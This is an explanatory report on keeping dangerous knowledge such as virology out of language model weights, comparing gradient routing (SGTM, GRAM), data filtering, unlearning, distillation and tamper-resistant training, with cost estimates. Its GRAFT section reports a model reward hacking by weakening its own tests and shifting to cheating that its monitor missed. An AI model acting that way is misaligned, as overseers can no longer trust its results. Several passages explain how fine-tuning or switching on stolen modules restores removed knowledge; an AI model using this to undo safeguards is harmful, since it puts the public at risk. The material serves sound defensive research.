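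Routing can capture more than the chosen examples. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. This matters for dangerous knowledge because no developer could list every text that contributes to it.

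Their test on virology gave a less clear result. They routed 20 words, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the whole model. After brief retraining on web text and then on two biology documents, the loss on biology was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on web text was only 0.03 higher. The procedure had removed some knowledge of biology, but much less than the initial increase of 1.69 would imply.

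### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the topic to be removed, and handles each text according to its label:

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | All | Reserved weights only |
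| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The texts in the second row have already trained the model to work without those weights, so deleting them does less damage.

The 2024 version blocked the error signal from passing back through certain activations, which also changed the gradients of weights in earlier layers. SGTM calculates every gradient normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero.

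Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses some dangerous texts. When 1% of the Spanish had no label, SGTM removed the language almost as well as a perfect filter. However, the model's English was weaker, only matching that of a filtered model that had completed about 80% of its training.

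They also measured how much Spanish had reached the weights that remain after deletion:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by this definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million weights.

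These figures may be too low. Deletion can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss without removing more knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests but not in the leakage test. Spanish is also much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

A more realistic test used English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The labels applied to whole articles, so an article about medicine could contain a lot of unlabelled biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. All the models had 254 million weights.

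The table gives the *compute penalty*, the share of an ordinary model's training compute that it could have gone without and still reached the same loss. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

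SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The filtered models have negative penalties for general knowledge because they used the freed compute to train on general articles. SGTM's 5% penalty (6% elsewhere in the paper) would amount to at least $15 million in a $300 million training run.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 350 steps for the SGTM and strictly filtered models, 325 for the weakly filtered model, and only 50 for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Restoring biology knowledge to the SGTM model is therefore about as hard as teaching it to a model trained without the labelled articles. Some of the SGTM model's biology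 knowledge seems to have been easier to recover, though, because its biology loss at first fell faster than that of a weakly filtered model with the same general ability.

The original training took 9,689 steps of about the same size, so even the slowest repair took only about 4% as much compute. This ratio is low by the repair test, unless the adversary already has an open model that is equally good at everything except biology. Adding biology to that model should take about as much compute as the repair, so the stolen model would save the adversary nothing.

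SGTM was much less useful for giving trusted users access. Even when the model kept its reserved weights, it had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so a medical laboratory would gain little from the full version. Looser settings reduced this penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deleting the weights also fell, to 88%, which was lower than with either filter.

### How GRAM works

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) aimed to make both versions useful. The company AE Studio developed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with the AI developer Anthropic. GRAM has a separate module for each dangerous topic, so a developer can give one customer access to the virology module and another access to the cybersecurity module.

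GRAM adds neurons to the feed-forward block of every layer and divides them into modules. The output of the enlarged block is a sum:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the ordinary block, which belongs to the *core*, and the other Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if that component is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. Suppose that, for one activation, the core produces 5, the virology module 2 and the cybersecurity module −1. The output is 7 with only virology on, 4 with only cybersecurity on, and 5 with both off. In GRAM, the label on the data determines which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses which are on afterwards, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses a learned router.

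Training proceeds in batches, each with one label:

1. For a batch of general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from them. With a probability called *core robustness*, a randomly chosen module also switches on and learns.
2. For a batch on a dangerous topic, the core and that topic's module make the predictions together. The module always learns, but the core learns only with a probability called *auxiliary spread*.
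3. All other modules stay off and do not change.

The core includes everything outside the modules, such as the attention mechanism. A third setting controls how often each topic's data appears, which matters when a topic makes up a tiny share of the data. Before releasing a model without virology knowledge, the developer deletes the virology module from every layer.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on all the data:

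compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needs to reach this model's loss ÷ steps it needs to reach its own final loss

A ratio of 1 means the two models predict the text equally well. The ratio is roughly one minus the compute penalty, so a 5% penalty gives a ratio of about 0.95.

To find the number of steps, the researchers fit a curve to the ordinary model's loss during training. In simplified form, the curve is

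loss after s steps = A × s^(−α)

where A and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.1 and the ordinary model reaches a virology loss of 2.50 after 10,000 steps. Another model, with its virology module deleted, has a loss of 2.75, which is 10% higher. The ordinary model passed that loss after 10,000 × 1.1^(−10) ≈ 3,900 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.39.

Much of the text in a virology paper is ordinary English, which a model can learn to predict without reading any virology, so the 39% figure does not mean that the model kept 39% of its knowledge of virology.

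The ratio shows what auxiliary spread does. On a collection of children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied it from 0, where the core never learns from the separated topics, to 1, where it always does:

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning to restore them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

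Stronger isolation leaves less of each topic behind but makes the whole model somewhat worse. The researchers chose 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for their more realistic experiments, so in the latter the core learned directly from about half of the dangerous batches.

Intermediate values of core robustness also work best. At 0, general performance was 0.98 without modules but only 0.87 with one switched on, because the modules had never been trained on general text. At 1, general performance without modules fell to 0.79, because the core had learned to depend on them.

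### Stories and dual-use subjects

The story collection has 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave modules to four of them, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, and trained a model with 26 million weights. For comparison, they also trained five filtered models. Four were each trained on the general stories plus one of these four topics, and the fifth was trained on the general stories alone.

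They also tried LoRA adapters, the small added grids that TEESlice can use as slices. In this version, the developer trains a core on filtered data, then freezes it and trains one adapter per topic. The last comparison was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions about a topic as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning to restore them |
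|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. The LoRA version removed more but was worse at general stories. The scores for removed topics are high for every method because all the stories share the same simple language.

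The difference is easier to see in the text the model wrote. One prompt described a boy who woke before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on. After the module was deleted, the story was still coherent but had tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of web pages, other code and general scientific papers. The general papers served as a control, so that a model without virology would still have learned how scientific papers are formatted.

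GRAM and the LoRA adapters both closely matched the results of filtering on general text, on the subjects they kept and on the subjects they removed. With its module on, GRAM reached a ratio of about 0.98 for virology, which means it was nearly as good as an ordinary model. SGTM had failed to achieve this with its default settings, although the two experiments used different data.

The modules also worked together. Virology performance stayed the same when the researchers switched on all four at once, even though GRAM had never been trained in that configuration. By contrast, adding all four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every subject. One GRAM model can therefore provide all 16 combinations of the four subjects, whereas filtering would need 16 training runs.

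LoRA remains a serious competitor to GRAM, because its core model never trains on labelled dangerous text and it is simpler to add to an existing training process. Roland and colleagues also built a version of GRAM with LoRA adapters as its modules. It performed much like the original, so the differences between the two methods come from how they train rather than the shape of their modules. But these experiments used little data on each subject, which favours LoRA because small adapters may not have the capacity for much more.

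### What half a million tokens can show

To check whether a subject was really gone, Roland and colleagues tried to elicit it by fine-tuning each 800-million-weight model on 512 passages from that subject, about 0.5 million tokens. They went through the passages up to 200 times and kept the best result. The model treated with MaxEnt recovered most of what it had lost. GRAM, filtering and LoRA resisted this retraining about equally well.

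This test can distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that a model has merely stopped using, which comes back after a few examples. It does not measure how much training would restore missing knowledge. Half a million tokens is 1.3% of the ordinary model's training data on each subject, and an adversary could download far more virology than that from public archives. In the Wikipedia experiment, full recovery took about 92 million tokens of biology. Roland and colleagues say that an adversary with much more data or compute should expect to recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

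The same problem affects the results on scale. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the data in proportion. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the ratio for the removed subjects fell, and fine-tuning restored less of it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes bypassing the protection as relatively harder and more expensive in larger models. But the adversary had the same half a million tokens each time. That was about 22% of the virology data for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, so larger models would probably have looked more resistant even if the method hadn't improved.

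The fall in the ratio before fine-tuning is better evidence. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves at virology mostly by learning general English, which the core can also learn, while a large model goes on to learn more virology itself. But they note in a companion article that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than the smaller ones. A core with 5 billion weights may lack more of what an ordinary model of its size knows and still help an attacker more than a smaller core would. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each, and a change in the training procedure made GRAM's score for the subject it kept unusually high at 5 billion weights.

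### Missing labels and absorption

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights and hid half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text, so their cores learned from the dangerous part of it. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained all the weights on it. With all modules deleted, GRAM's ratio for the four subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

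The core learned little, even though nothing prevented it from learning more. Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation *absorption*. Training on labelled texts first gives the module features that are useful for the whole subject. When an unlabelled text on that subject arrives, the module already predicts much of it, so little error remains for the core to learn from.

Suppose the model has to produce a value of 10 for some virology text, and the module has learned to supply 8 while the core supplies nothing, leaving an error of 2. If the core and the module learn equally from that error, the core will supply 1 and the module 9. With filtering there is no module, so the error would be the full 10, and the core would eventually learn to supply all of it.

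An older design called DEMix supports this account. It gives each subject its own expert but uses only one expert at a time, so the expert for a dangerous subject isn't used to predict unlabelled texts. When Cloud and colleagues left some texts unlabelled, deleting that expert did not remove the topic from the model.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by feeding text to their bilingual model without applying any masks. Relative to the size of the reserved weights, Spanish changed them much more than English did. But the remaining weights changed by similar amounts for both languages, which is hard to reconcile with the very low leakage. The researchers suspect the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. Roland and colleagues also consider the explanation unconfirmed.

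The size of GRAM's advantage may also depend on which labels are missing. Roland and colleagues hid labels at random, so the labelled half was a fair sample of each subject. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual or ambiguous texts, and a module trained on obvious examples might absorb those texts less well.

### Individual facts and unwanted behaviour

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a similar method, developed at about the same time. According to Roland and colleagues, it uses sparse masks to place individual facts in weights that a developer can delete. It handles many separate facts in a model of one size, whereas GRAM handles a few broad subjects in models of many sizes. GRAM also limits how often dangerous text can change the shared weights, which may isolate a subject better. Deleting individual facts would suit a developer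 who knows which ones are dangerous, but an ability such as designing a pathogen draws on many facts.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied gradient routing to behaviour, to try to prevent reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning gets a high score by cheating. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to combine numbers to reach a target and return a program that tested its answer. It could cheat by returning a weaker test. A monitor caught tests that accepted any answer but missed subtler cheating. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped returning tests that accepted any answer and instead removed one of the rules from the test in about 26% of its attempts.

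Their method, GRAFT, keeps the rewards unchanged and adds two adapters, *forget* and *retain*, to the frozen model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, and all other attempts update both. The model also practises on separate tasks where it cannot cheat, with only the retain adapter on. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

Before the researchers deleted one of the model's two adapters, it cheated with an always-passing test in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards, the rate for all kinds of cheating was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers instead trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the drop in cheating depended on the routing.

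Another experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on programming examples. Half of them contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the finished model did so on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on examples with all the cheating filtered out cheated on about 30%. The experiment used one training run per method.

Absorption may not explain these results. In the number task, the model found ways to cheat that the monitor could catch and never moved on to subtler ones, so there was little hidden cheating to absorb. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak, and in small exploratory experiments they did not see the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. GRAFT can also fail by storing useful skills in the forget adapter, so that they are lost when the developer deletes it.

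For a leaked model, removing a behaviour offers less protection than removing knowledge. A thief could train the remaining model to cheat again, and the test with the 32-billion-weight model used only a prompt to bring the behaviour back.

### Keeping the modules apart from the core

GRAM has not yet been tested under the conditions in which a developer would use it. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with laboratory work or break into a computer. They did not train the models to follow instructions, and they don't know whether such training would weaken the separation. Their largest model was far smaller than a frontier system. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is unsure whether it ever will. Some dangerous abilities may also overlap too much with general knowledge to be confined to a module.

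Even if the separation holds at full scale, someone who steals the modules along with the core can switch them on without having to repair the model. Roland and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised that number, the model's ability in the module's subject rose smoothly to the level of an ordinary model.

Storing the modules apart from the core conflicts with the most convenient way to use GRAM, which is to keep one model with all its modules on a server and switch them on for approved customers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) extends this idea with an untested proposal in which the model activates a virology module by itself, which triggers a check of the user's credentials. Both arrangements can stop an unapproved customer from getting answers about virology, but a thief who copies the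 server gets the virology module too.

A developer worried about theft would instead put only the core on most servers and keep each module on a few well-protected ones. The protected servers would also need a copy of the core, because a module adds to the core's output in every layer. If the core and a module ran on different machines, the machines would have to exchange activations at every layer for every token, and the largest GRAM model has 47 layers.

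Publishing the core would make the modules more attractive to steal. In the largest model, each module has about 350 million weights, which take up 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with about 10 gigabytes for the core. A thief could download the core legally and would need to steal only a module, so a limit on outgoing data designed to protect the whole model would be too loose to protect a module.

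## Removing knowledge by filtering, unlearning and distillation

A developer can try to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, such as virology, instead of storing it in a separate module that has to be withheld and could be stolen. The developer can filter the training data, or apply unlearning to a finished model and then distil the result into a new one. Either way, approved users lose the knowledge too.

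### Suppressed and missing knowledge

A model that fails every question about viruses may lack knowledge of them, or it may store the knowledge without using it. Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts about viruses in 100,000 weights, and one more weight multiplies whatever is retrieved from them. If unlearning sets that weight to 0, the model answers like one that was never trained on text about viruses. But an adversary can restore all 1,000 facts by setting that weight back to 1. If the facts were missing from the 100,000 weights, the adversary would have to find text that contains them and train those weights on it.

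A relearning test checks whether a model still has the knowledge by fine-tuning it and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. The best comparison is a model that never had the knowledge, since it will also learn something from the fine-tuning. If the tested model regains the knowledge much faster than the comparison model learns it, the knowledge was still there.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that doesn't need such a comparison. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked about other removed facts that can't be guessed from the first set. In the example above, teaching the model 100 of the facts would change the single weight and bring back the other 900. Their fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. They warn that tests on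 facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in pretraining.

The result of a relearning test depends on the strength of the attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ranks methods using a test with 50 documents and at most 500 training steps, and a stronger attack would recover more from all of them. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), models eventually relearned the knowledge after enough passes through the data, whichever method had been used to remove it, so the methods differed only in speed. With one common training algorithm, though, no model recovered anything, so a badly configured attack can make every method look safe.

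### Filtering out dual-use biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included extra scientific papers and practice questions. The researchers wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology. Their filter worked as follows:

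1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A keyword search flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the first stage of training.
3. The strong filter discarded everything flagged. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the last stage a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This cut the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%.

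In one check, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, so the strong filter also removed a lot of harmless text.

A version that used the classifier in both stages added 0.83% to the number of calculations in training, but 18% to the machine time. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with 15,600 to train one model. The increase in machine time may be larger because the GPUs were idle for part of the time.

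| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either version of WMDP-Bio. The filtered models scored about that with the options hidden and higher with the options shown, but the higher score may not reflect knowledge of biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but the options in the remaining questions probably still contained some clues.

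The filters did little harm to general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of papers about dual-use biology, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text.

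The attack was still cheap. It took 17 hours on two GPUs, about 0.2% of the machine time used to train the model, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could run it for thousands more steps at little cost, and that a different attack might work better. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But the papers used in this attack came from PubMed, a public database, and an adversary could find similar ones with a keyword list. Data would be a bigger obstacle if the dangerous knowledge weren't in published papers.

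In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the strictly filtered model recovered fully after training on about two-thirds as much biology text as the whole training set contained. The model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed one-seventh as much. Restoring the filtered model's biology knowledge took about 4% of the training compute, which was close to biology's share of the text, so it took about as much compute as teaching the subject in the first place. If this holds for larger models, restoring a topic that makes up 0.1% of the training text would take only around 0.1% of the training compute, however good the filter.

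### Anthropic's experiment and token-level filtering

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on general tests did not fall significantly.

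Chen and colleagues had compared six ways of identifying harmful text. The most accurate, which used the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a small fine-tuned model instead. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rechecked the documents flagged by the small model, the filter stopped working and WMDP scores rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to compare the classifiers. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

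Both experiments removed whole documents, but a harmless article can contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

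For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the version with blank markers had a 7,000-fold compute slowdown, meaning that an ordinary model could learn to predict medical text equally well with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents gave only about a 30-fold slowdown. Both slowdowns grew with model size, as Roland and colleagues also found for filtering.

These figures describe the model before anyone tries to repair it. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model:

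| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Removing documents | 1.5 |
| Not learning to predict medical tokens | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens with blanks | 13 |

With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning for the repair relative to their original training. RMU weakened fastest as models grew. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore makes the repair far less than 7,000 times harder.

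Here, removing documents gave only 1.5 times the resistance of unlearning, compared with about seven times in the Wikipedia experiment and more than ten times in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used different data and measures, and *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with a different safeguard, so the size of filtering's advantage is very uncertain.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical knowledge didn't stop the version with blank markers from learning to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, it declined them about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused many harmless requests as well.

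### Where filters fail

OpenAI said it had filtered the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). However, Casper and colleagues cite research that found this filtering ineffective. Developers rarely disclose how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

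O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but works less well for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering out a whole field has worked better than filtering out a niche topic.

Kyle O'Brien, who was lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, later worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He calls it insufficient by itself for open models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt.

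### How unlearning works

If the model already exists, filtering means training it again. Unlearning is much cheaper. It usually needs a *forget set* of examples to remove and a *retain set* of examples to preserve. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three common methods, each of which adjusts the weights to make a sum of two terms as small as possible:

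- *Gradient difference* minimises −(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set). If the losses are 2 and 3, the sum is 1. Raising the loss on the forget set to 6 lowers the sum to −3, so training makes the model worse at predicting dangerous text.
- *MaxEnt*, the method compared with GRAM, makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The second term is again the ordinary loss on the retain set.
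- *RMU* pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a random direction in chosen layers. Its second term keeps the activations for other text close to what they were.

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by editing its activations or corrupting certain inputs. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that this preserves general ability but may leave the knowledge intact. Like an external filter, such an intervention offers no protection if the weights leak.

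### Why a little fine-tuning restores the knowledge

More recent results are consistent with Deeb and Roger's. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of several unlearning methods was robust to attacks of 200 steps with eight examples per step. The paper's own method, K-FADE, was the most resistant to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, but fine-tuning on harmless biology papers still restored some of the dangerous knowledge. A developer can reapply K-FADE after each round of fine-tuning, but someone who stole the model would have no reason to do so.

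In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few examples from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the unlearned knowledge. Fine-tuning on cybersecurity also restored biology knowledge, and vice versa. Cybersecurity text doesn't teach virology, so the biology knowledge must still have been in the weights. It is as if one weight in the earlier example suppressed both subjects.

Researchers call it *benign relearning* when fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data restores knowledge that the data doesn't contain. This can happen by accident when an ordinary user adapts the model to a new task. The evidence is mixed on whether unrelated data can restore the knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting*, unrelated examples did not. But *BLUR* (2025) reports that general-purpose text brought back some biosecurity knowledge, and that data overlapping more with the unlearned material was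 more effective at restoring it. The results may differ because the studies tested different unlearning methods and defined unrelated text differently.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect to sentence structure, so training on harmless sentences can revive forgotten ones with a similar structure. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a mathematical explanation in which training on one text also changes the model's predictions for others, so a harmless text on a related topic can push those predictions back towards the suppressed knowledge. This explanation covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, not pretraining.

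A model that never learned the facts can also improve during such a test. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studied networks of linked facts rather than language models, found that even a model retrained without the forgotten facts recovered some of them. The model could presumably infer them from the facts it still had, and a developer can't hide facts that the rest of the training data implies.

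### Why imitating outputs isn't enough

Lee and colleagues asked whether unlearning would be robust if it worked perfectly on the surface. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and tried to remove the Korean. For comparison, they trained an *oracle*, a model of the same design that had seen only the English. The experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the bilingual model to give the same predictions as the oracle on both languages.
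2. They trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way.
3. They fine-tuned all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps.

After the imitation training, both copies matched the oracle almost perfectly. Yet the bilingual model quickly relearned Korean, while the new model learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

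The example of the 100,000 weights suggests why. Training on outputs rewards the right predictions, however the model produces them. A model that already has the knowledge can match the oracle by changing the one weight that suppresses it, and the training doesn't remove the knowledge stored in the other weights. The new model starts without that knowledge and doesn't learn it from the oracle's outputs.

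### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who wants to remove knowledge from a finished model usually has no model trained without that knowledge to use as a teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore made a teacher by applying an unlearning method (gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU) to the finished model. They then trained a new model from random weights to imitate it. The new models relearned the removed skills much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

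The teacher's quality affected how robust the distilled model was. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and distilling the RMU teacher produced a less robust student.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

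damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

A higher α means more damage, and β sets the amount of noise. Suppose a weight is 2, the random number is 0.5, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The damaged weight is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retained skills, or has gone through the training data once.

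More damage made the models more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For the language task, resistance rose roughly in line with compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining took. The researchers counted compute in training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher, so the real saving is probably smaller. UNDO also requires the developer to label only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to check all of it.

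The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The model became more resistant to relearning that knowledge, but its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, because they used only 0.015% as much data as Google used to pretrain the model. Nobody has yet shown that UNDO can match filtering on a model of this kind.

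### What each dollar of protection buys

The table compares the developer's cost with the adversary's for a hypothetical $100 million training run. It combines results from separate, small experiments, so it shows only rough proportions. The repair costs for unlearning and filtering come from the Wikipedia experiment. The table assumes that unlearning costs 0.01% of training and that a distilled model is as hard to repair as a filtered one.

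| Method | Developer's extra cost | Adversary's repair cost | Repair cost per developer dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | $0.01 million | $0.5 million | $50 |
| Filtering before training | $0.8 million | $3.6 million | About $4 |
| Unlearning, then distillation | $60–80 million | $3.6 million | About $0.05 |

Unlearning has by far the best ratio, but only because it costs almost nothing. The adversary also pays the least to repair it. For a developer who hasn't started training, spending another $0.8 million on a filter raises the repair cost by about $3 million. Even if filtering cost 18% as much as the training run, as the machine time in *Deep Ignorance* suggests, it would be much cheaper than distillation.

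Distillation makes more sense once the model exists, because training it again on filtered data would cost the full $100 million. Developers also often distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If they already plan to do this, applying unlearning to the large model first would add very little to the cost.

Distillation leaves the original model with all its dangerous knowledge, though, and a thief would not need to restore any of it. The developer therefore has to delete or guard the original, whereas filtering the training data from the start avoids creating such a model.

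## Binding safety to capability through tamper-resistant training

A little fine-tuning can undo unlearning, and tamper-resistant training is meant to make that fine-tuning fail. This approach is the opposite of separation, because the developer tries to bind safety and capability so tightly that anyone who changes the weights to remove a safeguard either makes no progress or damages the whole model. If this worked, the developer would not need to withhold any weights when releasing the model.

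### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who has all the weights and can fine-tune them for several hundred steps, but lacks the compute for a significant fraction of the original pretraining.

TAR starts with an unlearning method similar to RMU. It then repeats this loop 750 times:

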